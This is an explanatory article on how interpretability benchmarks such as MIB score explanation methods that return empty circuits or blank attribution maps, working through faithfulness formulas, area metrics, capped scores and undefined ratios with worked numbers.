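# How interpretability benchmarks should score explanation methods that return nothing

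## What does it mean for an explanation method to return nothing?

Interpretability is the study of how AI models arrive at their outputs. A neural network has too many parameters for anyone to work out the reasons for a decision by reading them, so researchers build explanation methods. An explanation method takes a model and an input, task or component, and returns an account of why the model behaves as it does. Different methods often explain the same decision differently, and researchers use benchmarks to compare the methods. A benchmark runs each method on the same cases, scores every explanation with a fixed formula, and ranks the methods by their scores.

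That scheme works well as long as every method returns an explanation for every case, but many don't. A search may run out of time, a method may abstain, or the output may be blank. Any output without explanatory content is an empty result, and whoever runs the benchmark has to decide how to handle it.

### From explanations to scores

An attribution map gives each input feature an importance score. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank's model that rejects a loan application. The map gives the applicant's income a score that counts against approval, because the income is too low. For an image classifier, the features are pixels, and people usually draw the map as a heatmap. A map that is zero everywhere is an empty result.

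A benchmark needs a metric to score a map. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) defines a metric as a function that returns a single real number for the quality of an explanation. The best-known metric, Deletion, masks the pixels that the map ranks highest, a few at a time, and records the model's output after each step. If those pixels mattered to the model, the output falls quickly, so a lower average output means a better score.

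A circuit explains the model's internals by picking out a subset of components and connections that supposedly carries out some task. In one heavily studied task, a language model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". A proposed circuit for this task might consist of several attention heads (parts of the model that move information between words) and the connections between them.

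Researchers test such a proposal by ablation, which means replacing a component's activation to remove its contribution. They ablate everything outside the circuit and check whether the model still prefers "Mary". *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods of this kind, replaces each activation with the value the component would take on a different, fixed input. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) replaces it with zero.

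The usual score is faithfulness, the share of the model's task performance that the circuit recovers. Write *m* for the logit difference, which is how much more strongly the model favours the right answer than the wrong one. Mueller and colleagues then define the faithfulness of a circuit *C* in a network *N* as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where ∅ is the empty circuit, the model with every component ablated. With invented numbers: if the full model has a logit difference of 3, the fully ablated model has −1, and the circuit alone has 2, then the circuit's faithfulness is (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.75. The scale doesn't stop at 0 and 1. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out for a similar measure, a circuit can recover more than 100% of the difference, or a negative percentage if it favours the wrong answer.

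The last step is to combine many case scores into one benchmark score, usually by taking their mean. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) defines a circuit's faithfulness score as the expected value of its per-example score over the task's dataset. Mueller and colleagues add a step by measuring faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from a thousandth of the model's connections up to all of them, and computing an area from the resulting curve. Both calculations require a number from every case.

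### Four events that leave the same blank

An empty result appears in a results file as a row of zeros, an empty list or a missing value. At least four different events can produce it.

In the best case, an empty result is a correct finding that nothing matters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time still found brain regions that seemed to respond. Similarly, attribution, circuit discovery and several other families of interpretability methods have all produced plausible-looking explanations of networks with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so a method that looked for a learned mechanism in it and returned nothing would be right.

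A method can also abstain, withholding an answer that it rates as unreliable. Stradiotti and colleagues train a classifier to estimate the quality of each explanation. When the estimate falls below a chosen threshold, their system withholds both the explanation and the prediction and leaves the decision to a person. They do this because a poor explanation can persuade people to accept a wrong prediction, which can make it worse than no explanation.

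A method can also abstain on individual components. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2026) reruns circuit discovery on many random subsamples of the data. It keeps a component that appears consistently enough across the runs, rules out one that is consistently absent, and abstains otherwise. The final circuit omits both the ruled-out components and the abstentions, so a reader who sees only the circuit can't tell whether a missing neuron was consistently absent or appeared inconsistently. In principle, a circuit could even be empty because the method abstained on every component.

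A method can also return nothing because it ran out of time. In *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring*, Bassan, Gur and colleagues (2025) ran Anchors, which searches for a small set of input features sufficient to determine the model's prediction, with a limit of 600 seconds per case. On a set of incident logs from Volvo IT, Anchors returned an explanation for 4.26% of predictions. The failures on the other 95.74% are evidence of how slowly Anchors runs on long inputs, but not of which features the model used.

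Methods that produce counterfactual explanations fail in the same way. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the model's outcome, such as a higher income that would have got a loan approved. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) recorded 43 requests on which one method hit its 30-second limit and one on which another method used up its search budget. Limits on time or memory can also rule out whole experiments. The results table in *MIB* has dashes where a method needed too much of either to run on the larger models.

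Finally, thresholds and arithmetic can produce a degenerate output, meaning that the method runs to completion but returns nothing. As an alternative to Anchors, Bassan and colleagues propose a network that explains itself. It gives every input feature a value between 0 and 1 and keeps the features that reach 0.5, while a penalty during training encourages short explanations. If the penalty is too heavy, no feature reaches 0.5 and the explanation is the empty set, even though a lower cut-off would have kept something. In circuit discovery, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) uses a greedy procedure that selects the highest-scoring connections and then prunes any that lead nowhere or come from nowhere. If a very small selection never joined up, pruning could remove all of it, although in practice the pruned circuit usually stays close to its target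 size.

When a method returns nothing, it may have failed, or it may have correctly found that nothing was there. These cases are easy to tell apart in principle but sometimes impossible to tell apart in practice. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced computations inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote rhyming poems, and found internal features for the planned rhyme word in about half of the poems examined. For the other poems, either the tool may have lacked features for those words, which would make the blank a failure, or the model may not have planned, which would make it a correct finding. The researchers could not determine which explanation was right.

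### An empty output is not the same as an undefined metric

An explanation is empty when the method returns nothing. A metric may still have a value for an empty explanation, and it may have no value for a non-empty one, because that depends on the metric's formula and the case being scored.

The faithfulness formula shows both. For the empty circuit, the numerator is *m*(∅) − *m*(∅), which is zero. In the invented example the score is 0 / 4 = 0, so an explanation with no content gets a defined score. The full circuit normally scores 1. But if ablating every component leaves the logit difference on a prompt unchanged, then *m*(*N*) = *m*(∅), and the full circuit scores 0 / 0, which is undefined even though the explanation contains the entire model.

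A denominator close to zero can also distort a score. Wu and colleagues found that extremely poor faithfulness on single examples often comes from how the metric is defined rather than from a defect in the circuit. These scores tend to occur where the model's own behaviour, the denominator of their ratio, is small. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* computes a ratio for each example and then averages the ratios, so a single zero denominator leaves the whole average undefined.

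Attribution maps show the same split. Quantus' *Tutorial Handle Changes In Predictions*, written for a software library of explanation metrics, computes maps for 32 images and measures how much each map changes when the image changes slightly. The metric has an optional setting that makes it return NaN ("not a number") whenever the small change to the image also changes the model's prediction. All 20 of the images displayed have a score with the setting off, but 8 have NaN when it is on, even though the method under test produced a map for each of them.

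The two problems can also coincide. Kostrzewa and Zięba use a robustness score that is an average over a method's valid counterfactuals, so it is undefined when there are none. *Overlap Number of Balls Model-Agnostic CounterFactuals (ONB-MACF)* (2024) prints "Na" in its tables where a method found no counterfactual for any of 200 instances.

A script therefore can't filter out empty results by deleting every NaN row. It would delete 8 good maps from the Quantus example and keep an empty circuit whose score is 0.

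### Fill in, drop, or report separately

When a method returns nothing, a benchmark can fill in a score, drop the case from the average, or report such cases separately. The table below uses invented scores on four cases, where higher is better.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Case 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Case 3 | empty | 0.6 |
| Case 4 | empty | 0.5 |
| Mean with empty cases dropped | 0.85 | 0.65 |
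| Mean with empty cases scored 0 | 0.425 | 0.65 |
| Mean with empty cases scored 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.65 |
| Coverage | 50% | 100% |

Dropping the blanks gives the answered-only mean, and A wins comfortably. Half of its lead comes from skipping the two cases that B did worst on; B averages 0.75 on cases 1 and 2. Filling in a score for each blank gives the all-case mean. B wins with a fill of 0, the two methods tie with a fill of 0.45, and A wins with a fill of 0.5, though only the fill value has changed.

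Reporting separately means publishing the answered-only mean next to coverage, the share of all benchmark cases on which the method returned a non-empty result. A then has 0.85 at 50% coverage and B has 0.65 at 100%, and the reader must decide which is preferable. This is less convenient than a single ranking, but it keeps more information, because

all-case mean = coverage × answered-only mean + (1 − coverage) × fill score.

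Readers can calculate the all-case mean from the two published numbers, using whatever fill score they think fair, but they can't recover coverage from an all-case mean alone.

Published work contains all of these choices, often in combination. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) reports how often a method changes the model's decision, then computes its other metrics on the successes only. *DASH* (2026), which compares counterfactual methods against known best answers, keeps unsuccessful searches in the denominator. Kostrzewa and Zięba report coverage, robustness on answered requests only, and an end-to-end figure that counts every failed request as zero. For the method with the timeouts, on one dataset, the answered-only figure is 58.5% and the end-to-end figure is 53.1%.

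*CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) includes coverage among the standard metrics of its counterfactual benchmark, but a method can return a result that doesn't work. In Kostrzewa and Zięba's experiments, a method called ROAR-LIME returned a candidate for every request on a wine-quality dataset, which is 100% coverage, but only 72.8% of those candidates changed the model's decision. A paper that counted successes instead of returns would report 72.8% for the same run.

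### What this means for an auditor

Benchmark rankings are partly advice about which methods to use. Mueller and colleagues intend their public leaderboards to show users of interpretability tools the state of the art. One such user might be an auditor who has to check a model before a bank or a hospital relies on it.

On the Volvo IT logs, an auditor who scored only the explanations a method returned could choose a tool that leaves about 96 predictions in 100 unexplained. Bassan and colleagues verified that 52.17% of the explanations Anchors returned were sufficient, meaning that the chosen features fixed the prediction. The figure for their self-explaining network was 48.01% under the wider of two hyperparameter searches, so Anchors looks better by this measure. Over all predictions, however, Anchors gave a sufficient explanation for only 2.22%, while the network's figure was still 48.01%.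 The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because Anchors was explaining a conventionally trained network and the self-explaining network was explaining itself. Under the narrower search, the self-explaining network reached 60.59% and did better than Anchors on both measures.

High coverage doesn't guarantee quality either. A method that always returns an explanation will return one even for a network with random weights. An auditor who worries about being misled may reasonably prefer a method that explains half the cases and explains them well.

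The reason a method returns nothing matters as much as how often it does so. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a lending model uses applicants' postcodes, and the results file lists their importance as zero. If the method examined the model and found no effect, the zero is some evidence that the model doesn't use postcodes. If the method timed out and the software filled in zeros, the auditor has learned nothing and may sign off on the model anyway. Blanks of this second kind will not be rare. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that their methods can sometimes flag worrying reasoning that a model's answers don't reveal, but they estimated that they got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. At that rate, an auditor with 100 suspicious prompts would lack a satisfying account of about 75.

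## What score does an empty circuit get?

An empty circuit has a faithfulness of 0 because the formula assigns 0 to the fully ablated model. Whether 0 is a bad score depends on how a benchmark combines it with other numbers and on how competing methods score. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) is useful for checking this because Mueller and colleagues publish scores for ten methods and a random control on the same tasks.

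### How MIB scores a method

MIB tests circuits on four kinds of task: completing sentences like the one about Mary and John, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about object colours, and school science questions, which come in an easy and a challenging set. The four language models range from GPT-2 Small, with 117 million parameters, to Llama-3.1, with 8 billion. The main results cover 11 task-model pairs.

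Each score starts from a circuit's faithfulness, *f*(*C*) = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅)), where *m* is the logit difference.

MIB takes its replacement activations from a counterfactual prompt, usually a version of the original with a different right answer. With every component ablated, the model behaves as it would on the counterfactual prompt, so it normally gives the counterfactual's answer the higher logit. A faithfulness of 0 then means that the model gives a much higher logit to the wrong answer, rather than equal logits to both. Suppose the logit difference is 3 for the full model and −3 for the empty circuit. A circuit that gives both answers equal logits has a logit difference of 0 and a faithfulness of (0 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.5.

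Larger circuits usually recover more of the model's behaviour, so comparing two methods at a single size could be misleading, which is why Mueller and colleagues use ten. Size *k* is the proportion of the model's edges (the connections between its components) that the circuit may contain. Its values are one, two and five thousandths, the same numbers of hundredths and of tenths, and finally 1. Plotting *f* against *k* gives a curve, and MIB computes two areas from it:

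$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best.

The benchmark needs both metrics because researchers use "faithfulness" for two different aims. Some want the components that help the model do the task, while others want every component that affects the task, including those that push against the right answer. A circuit that leaves out the harmful components can do better than the full model, which takes *f* above 1, improving CPR but worsening CMD. Mueller and colleagues therefore build a separate circuit for each metric, adding the edges with the highest scores for CPR and those with the largest absolute scores for CMD.

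### A submission that is empty at every size

Mueller and colleagues don't report a score for a submission that contains an empty circuit at all nine sizes up to *k* = 0.5, so the calculation below applies their formulas to this case.

Faithfulness is 0 at the first nine sizes. At *k* = 1 the circuit is the whole model, so *f* = 1 whatever the method did. Mueller and colleagues approximate the areas with the trapezoidal rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines. This gives

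CMD ≈ (0.5 − 0.001) × 1 + (1 − 0.5) × (1 + 0)/2 = 0.499 + 0.25 = 0.749

CPR ≈ (0.5 − 0.001) × 0 + (1 − 0.5) × (0 + 1)/2 = 0.25

The entire CPR of 0.25 comes from the last segment, where the rule draws a straight line from the empty circuit's score at half size to the full model's score, so none of it is due to the method. Using the value at each segment's left end instead would give the same submission a CPR of 0 and a CMD of 0.999, while using the value at the right end would give a CPR of 0.5 and a CMD of 0.499.

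Some of the ten sizes also affect the areas much more than others. The next table gives the scores of hypothetical methods that return nothing up to a certain size and a perfectly faithful circuit (*f* = 1) at every larger size.

| Empty up to *k* = | Perfect from *k* = | CMD | CPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.014 | 0.985 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.149 | 0.850 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.349 | 0.650 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.749 | 0.250 |

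A method can fail at the four smallest circuit sizes with almost no effect on its score. Yet people want circuits largely because they are small, and 1% of a model's edges is much easier to study than half of them. The third row shows a method that finds nothing until it is allowed to keep half the model's edges. Its CMD of 0.349 would still beat information flow routes, a published method, on 10 of the 11 pairings.

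### Published methods that do no better

Mueller and colleagues' random control gives every edge a random importance score and averages the results over three runs. Across the 11 pairings, its CMD ranges from 0.68 to 0.75 and its CPR from 0.25 to 0.32. On Llama-3.1, its CMD is always 0.74 or 0.75 and its CPR 0.25 or 0.26. These are almost exactly the all-empty scores, so a random half of Llama's edges seems to recover about as much of the task as no edges.

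Some real methods land in the same place.

| Entry | Task and model | CMD | CPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-empty submission (calculated) | any | 0.749 | 0.25 |
| Information flow routes | names, Llama-3.1 | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| Node attribution patching | names, Llama-3.1 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Node attribution patching | easy science, Llama-3.1 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Node attribution patching | challenging science, Llama-3.1 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
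| Edge attribution patching, mean ablation | object colours, Llama-3.1 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (inputs) | names, Llama-3.1 | 0.01 | 2.08 |

The information flow routes method keeps an edge when one component's output closely resembles the next one's input, without testing whether the edge affects the answer. On the name task with Llama-3.1, it scores worse than an empty circuit on both metrics. A CPR below 0.25 requires negative faithfulness at some circuit sizes, meaning the circuit made the model favour the wrong answer more strongly than full ablation did.

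Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each component without running a separate experiment for each. The version that scores nodes, which are the components themselves, has a CPR of 0.26 on three tasks with Llama-3.1, within 0.01 of an empty submission's score. However, its CMD on the name task is a respectable 0.29. The edge version with mean ablation shows a similar split, with a CMD of 0.16 and a CPR of 0.13. Whether a method does better than an empty circuit therefore depends on the task and the metric.

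Every published method with a full set of scores beats the empty submission on both metrics when scores are averaged over all 11 pairings. Information flow routes average about 0.61 on CMD, compared with 0.72 for random circuits and 0.749 for the empty submission. Individual scores can also vary considerably. On the challenging science questions, information flow routes had a CMD of 0.76 on the public test set and 0.53 on the private one.

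Newer methods beat the empty circuit's score by a wider margin. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which three teams submitted circuit methods to MIB. Among the leading submissions, the worst CMD was 0.57 and the worst CPR was 0.35, although several of these submissions have no entry for the larger models.

Explanation methods do worse in the same comparison when a circuit has to explain the answer to one particular prompt. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) applied edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, the best performer on MIB, to individual astronomy questions. On average, it needed about 100,000 edges, 25.9% of the model, before it beat randomly chosen edges. Good small circuits did exist, and Wu and Barez found them by searching over many candidates. On average, these circuits recovered about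 60% of the model's performance on a multiple-choice question with 1.3% of its edges.

The "Score" column on MIB's public leaderboard makes the gap between methods that find a circuit and methods that return an empty one look smaller than it is. It passes each CPR or CMD through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to between 0 and 1, and averages the results. A perfect CMD of 0 becomes 0.5, and the all-empty score of 0.749 becomes about 0.68. The leaderboard also displays the plain average, which is easier to compare with the all-empty score.

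### How a circuit ends up empty

Nobody has to submit a blank file on purpose. The rules for measuring and cleaning up circuits can produce one.

MIB measures circuit size in edges, and including a node counts as including all of its outgoing edges. GPT-2 Small, for example, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP (a block that processes each word position separately), and Wu and Barez count 32,491 edges in it. A head in the first layer feeds three separate inputs on each of the 132 heads in later layers, all 12 MLPs and the output. That makes 396 + 12 + 1 = 409 edges, or 1.26% of the total. The limit at *k* = 0.01 is 324 edges, so if a method ranks that head first and can't skip it, the method's circuit is empty at the four smallest sizes. A head in the last layer has only two outgoing edges and fits under every limit.

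Mueller and colleagues ran into this problem at small sizes, where one whole component can exceed the limit, leaving "multiple points at which the circuit is empty". They solved it by running node attribution patching on single neurons, each of which counts as a small fraction of its component's edges. They did not change the scoring. Based on the table of imaginary methods above, four empty circuits at the small end could have worsened CMD by at most 0.014 if every larger circuit was perfect, so the switch to neurons probably matters more for the usefulness of the circuits than for the ranking.

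The size limits allow empty circuits. Arad and colleagues describe *k* as the maximum proportion of components that may remain, and participants could submit a circuit as a list of edges marked true or false. A list with every edge marked false meets every limit. The instructions ask for nine circuits of different sizes, so a strict checker could reject nine empty circuits, but one or two among larger circuits would comply.

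Pruning can also produce an empty circuit. The simplest way to build a circuit is to take the highest-scoring edges, but Mueller and colleagues warn that the result often contains no complete path from the model's input to its output. For example, if the limit is three edges and the top three are all in the middle of the network, pruning the edges that don't connect to both the input and the output removes all three.

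A greedy search avoids part of the problem. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, describe a version that starts at the output, works backwards by adding the best edges that feed the circuit so far, and then prunes disconnected parts. Every edge it picks leads to the output, but with a very small limit the search could stop before it reaches the input, and a strict pruning rule would again remove everything.

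Nikankin and colleagues also propose a method that can't return an empty circuit. It uses an integer linear program to find the set of edges with the highest total score that satisfies certain constraints. The input and output must both be in the circuit, and every other node in it needs at least one incoming and one outgoing edge. Any solution therefore contains a complete path from input to output. This prevents accidental empty circuits, but the method must also return a path when every edge has a worthless score.

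Another of their techniques recomputes edge scores on resampled data and drops any edge whose confidence interval doesn't lie clearly on one side of zero. On the name task with GPT-2 Small, 9.1% of the edges with non-negligible scores switched sign between samples. Dropping unstable edges improved CPR in all six validation comparisons, but its effect on CMD was mixed. On the name task, CMD improved from 0.056 to 0.035 for Gemma-2 but worsened from 0.025 to 0.285 for Qwen-2.5. Leaving out doubtful components is sensible if the aim is to avoid false claims about the model, but CMD can penalize it heavily.

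An empty circuit's score also depends on the evaluation software. The formula needs no special rule for empty circuits, but a program could still stop with an error, or skip the empty sizes and compute the area from the rest. If it skipped them, an all-empty submission would have only one point left, at *k* = 1, and the area from a single point is 0, which is a perfect CMD. Anyone who runs such a benchmark can test for this by submitting a file with every edge marked false. The result should be a faithfulness of 0 at all nine sizes, a CMD of 0.749 and a CPR of 0.25.

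### When the denominator is close to zero

So far the denominator, *m*(*N*) − *m*(∅), has not been a problem. MIB helps keep it away from zero in two ways. It scores each circuit on a whole dataset, and according to Arad and colleagues, it concentrates on models that get at least 75% of a task right. Ablating all of a model that does the task well normally changes its behavior a lot.

Neither protection holds for a single prompt. Wu and Barez took three random multiple-choice questions about marketing and looked for a circuit behind each of the model's answers. They measured performance as the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones. They used the model's performance on a corrupted question, one without the cue needed to answer it, in place of the fully ablated model's performance. The two are equivalent because their ablation replaces each activation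 with its value on the corrupted question.

They call the resulting ratio the normalized faithfulness score (NFS). The last column, NDF, is their replacement for it.

| | Full model | Model on corrupted question | Circuit | NFS | NDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 (5,000 edges) | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| Query 2 (250,000 edges) | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| Query 3 (5,000 edges) | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

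On Query 1, the model performs almost equally badly on the original and corrupted questions, so the score's denominator, the gap between the two, is only 0.12. A modest difference between the circuit and the model therefore produces a score of 2.15, which would mean the circuit recovered 215% of the model's performance.

On Query 2, the model does better on the corrupted question than on the original, which makes the denominator negative. The circuit scores above 1 because it prefers the right answer less than the model does (0.09 against 0.17). A higher score on this question therefore doesn't mean a better circuit, since the score rises as the circuit gets worse at answering.

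The third circuit really is bad, because the model strongly prefers the right option and the circuit slightly prefers the wrong ones. Its score of −1.57 is a reasonable warning. An empty circuit would score exactly 0 on all three questions. By NFS, it would rank above the circuit for Query 3 but below the circuits for Query 1 and Query 2. One of those two higher scores results from a small denominator and the other from a negative one.

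### A bounded score and the price of a wrong answer

Normalized deviation faithfulness (NDF) is Wu and Barez's remedy. With *L* for performance, *M* for the model, *q* for the question, *q*′ for its corrupted version and *C* for the circuit,

$$\text{NDF}(C) = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{L(M(q)) - L(C(q))}{L(M(q)) - L(M(q'))}\right|,\ 1\right)$$

The fraction is the distance between the circuit and the model, measured in units of the gap between the original and the corrupted question. It equals 1 − NFS, so the formula shortens to

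$$\text{NDF} = 1 - \min(|1 - \text{NFS}|,\ 1)$$

A circuit that matches the model exactly gets 1. Overshooting lowers the score as much as undershooting by the same amount, and scores always range from 0 to 1. On Query 2, NFS is 1.32, the distance is 0.32 and NDF is 0.68.

An empty circuit has an NFS of 0, so its distance is 1 and its NDF is 0. The circuit on Query 3 has a distance of 2.57, which the cap reduces to 1, so this badly wrong explanation also gets an NDF of 0.

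The cap affects whether a method should guess or return nothing. Suppose a method's circuit for some prompt has a 10% chance of being perfect and a 90% chance of being as wrong as the one for Query 3. Returning it gives an expected NDF of 0.1, and returning nothing gives 0. Under NDF, guessing can never score worse than returning nothing. Without the cap, where a smaller distance is better, guessing gives an expected distance of 0.9 × 2.57 = 2.31, compared with 1 for returning nothing. The method should then return nothing unless its circuit has at least a 61% chance of being perfect.

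CMD has no cap, so it is the better metric in this respect. Information flow routes could get 0.83 on the name task because circuits that make the model more wrong than full ablation add more to the distance than an empty circuit does. If Mueller and colleagues capped the distance at 1, the all-empty score of 0.749 would become the worst possible CMD, and a wild guess could never score worse than an empty circuit.

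The case for the cap is that a single prompt can produce an enormous ratio. A question with a denominator of 0.001 could outweigh hundreds of others in an average, for reasons that have little to do with the circuit. Wu and Barez need a metric they can average over many ordinary questions, and NDF is more stable than NFS. But the cap at 1 is stricter than stability requires. A cap at 2 would also bound the metric, with scores from −1 to 1. The empty circuit would still score 0, the circuit for Query 1 would score −0.15, and the one for Query 3 would score −1.

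If the model performs identically on the original and corrupted questions, NDF and NFS both divide by zero, so both scores are undefined for every circuit, even with a cap.

### Averaging before or after dividing

A benchmark can average performance over all prompts and then compute one ratio (the ratio of means), or compute a ratio for each prompt and average the ratios (the mean of ratios). The two methods can give completely different scores.

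Wu and Barez's three questions show how much the mean of the ratios can differ from the ratio of the means. No benchmark would really pool them, because the circuits have different sizes, but the arithmetic is the same. The mean of the three published NFS values is (2.15 + 1.32 − 1.57) / 3 = 0.63. For the ratio of means, the numerators (the circuit's performance minus the model's on the corrupted question) add up to 0.26 − 0.30 − 0.66 = −0.70. The denominators add up to 0.12 − 0.22 + 0.43 = 0.33, so the ratio is about −2.1.

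An empty circuit scores 0 either way. It therefore ranks below these circuits under the mean of ratios and well above them under the ratio of means, even though the explanations and prompts are the same.

The ratio of means is usually safer, because one small denominator has little effect on the sum. But positive and negative gaps can cancel, as they partly do here, and leave a small total. The ratio also gives more weight to prompts on which ablation makes a large difference, which may not suit the question. Measuring how well a method explains a typical prompt requires averaging per-prompt scores, with something like NDF to keep extreme scores from dominating the average.

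Comparisons between a per-prompt average and an average over the dataset are unreliable. Wu and Barez report that, on the name task with GPT-2 Small, 1,000-edge circuits for single prompts recovered less than 50% of the model's performance on average, while a circuit of the same size for the whole task recovered roughly 65% of the model's overall performance. They attribute the difference to noisy gradients and interactions between edges. Both explanations are plausible, but some of the difference could also come from averaging per prompt in one case and over the dataset in the other.

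*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) identifies six ways in which ablation experiments commonly vary and finds, in three well-known circuits, that faithfulness is highly sensitive to the set-up. The empty circuit scores 0 under any kind of ablation, but the meaning of that 0 depends on which activations are used. With counterfactual activations it usually means that the ablated model prefers the wrong answer, whereas with average activations it may mean that the model has hardly any preference.

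### Circuits with a known answer

Another approach is to compare a circuit with the correct one, which requires a model whose circuit is known in advance. Mueller and colleagues include such a model in MIB because nobody knows the best and worst possible faithfulness for an ordinary model. Following an earlier project called InterpBench, they trained a small six-layer transformer to do the name task using a circuit they had specified.

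With a known circuit, a benchmark can count edges. Recall is the share of the true edges that the method found, and precision is the share of the edges it returned that are true:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN} \qquad\qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}$$

Here *TP* is the number of true edges in the returned circuit, *FN* the number of true edges missing from it, and *FP* the number of false edges in it. Suppose the known circuit has 20 edges and the method returns none. Recall is 0 / 20 = 0. Precision is 0 / 0, which is undefined, because the method returned no edges that could be right or wrong.

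An empty circuit's undefined precision matters when a benchmark averages precision over several models. A method with precisions of 0.8 and 0.6 and one empty circuit has a mean of 0.70 if the benchmark excludes the empty circuit, 0.47 if it scores it 0, and 0.80 if it scores it 1 on the grounds that the method made no mistakes. F1, which combines precision and recall, avoids the problem when computed directly from the counts, as 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*). For the empty circuit, this gives 0 / 20 = 0. Software that calculates F1 from precision and recall will still encounter the undefined value.

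Methods that depend on a threshold can easily return an empty circuit. ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), a widely used method from 2023, starts from the full model and greedily removes the least important edges, as *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (2025) summarises it. If the threshold is higher than the effect of any edge, ACDC will remove them all. A researcher who tries many thresholds will therefore get the full model at one end and an empty circuit, whose precision is undefined, at the other.

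Recall and precision also measure something different from faithfulness. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) found that high overlap between circuits doesn't always imply high faithfulness. One missing edge can break an otherwise correct circuit. An empty circuit, however, scores 0 on both recall and faithfulness.

MIB reports AUROC for its known circuit, rather than precision or recall. AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the share of true edges included against the share of false edges included as the circuit grows. The empty circuit is the point (0, 0) on that curve and the full model is (1, 1), so the calculation doesn't need precision. A submission that is empty at every size below the full model has only those two points, and the straight line between them gives an area of 0.5. This score, too, is calculated from the definition, not taken from a published entry.

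An empty circuit with an AUROC of 0.5 would beat three of the published entries. Random circuits got 0.44, node attribution patching got 0.30, and edge activation patching, which measures the exact effect of ablating each edge, got 0.28. Yet edge activation patching had the best CMD of any method, 0.02, on the name task with GPT-2 Small. The known circuit used to compute AUROC comes from one small, specially trained model, so a low score isn't enough to conclude that the method is bad. But ranking methods by AUROC alone would put an empty circuit above it.

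## What score does an all-zero attribution map get?

An empty circuit has a faithfulness of 0 whenever the formula is defined. The score of a blank map, an attribution map that is zero everywhere, depends on the metric. It can be the best possible on one metric and the worst on another, and on several metrics a blank map has no score until a programmer picks one.

### How a map comes out blank

Many image benchmarks test class activation maps, or CAMs. The last convolutional layer of an image classifier holds a stack of channels, each of which is a coarse grid of activations. A CAM method gives every channel a weight and adds up the weighted grids. Grad-CAM, the best-known version, computes

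$$L = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\right)$$

where *A*ᵏ is the grid for channel *k*, and the weight α is the average gradient of the class score with respect to that channel. ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with 0.

Grad-CAM's final ReLU can erase the map. Suppose two channels both have an activation of 2 at some position, with weights of 0.1 and −0.3. The sum is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the map doesn't show that the first channel supported the class. If this happens at every position, the whole map is zero. *Understanding Character Recognition using Visual Explanations Derived from the Human Visual System* (2021) traces zeros in Grad-CAM maps to negative weights in this way.

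The ReLU removes negative values, which, according to *Grad-CAM* (2016), indicate confusion with other classes in the picture. The paper reports that removing the ReLU raised localization error by 15.3%. *Dilated Convolution with Learnable Spacings makes visual models more aligned with humans* (2024) proposes applying the ReLU before summing the channels, so that negative contributions can't cancel positive ones.

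Gradients can also vanish. *RSI-Grad-CAM* (Lucas, Lerma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a one-input model, *f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*). Its output climbs from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is 0, so a gradient method gives the input no importance, even though it produced the entire output. Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a baseline input (here 0) to the real one, correctly gives the input an importance of 2 × 0.5 = 1.

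When a classifier is almost certain of its answer, small changes to the input barely change the predicted probability, so its gradients are close to zero. Lucas and colleagues ran Grad-CAM on 12,525 photographs that a standard network had classified correctly, and found that "dark" heatmaps came from images where the predicted probability was close to 1. Blank maps are therefore not a random sample of a benchmark's cases. Computing gradients from the score before the final softmax (the step that turns scores into probabilities) avoids this problem at the output, but gradients can still vanish in earlier layers.

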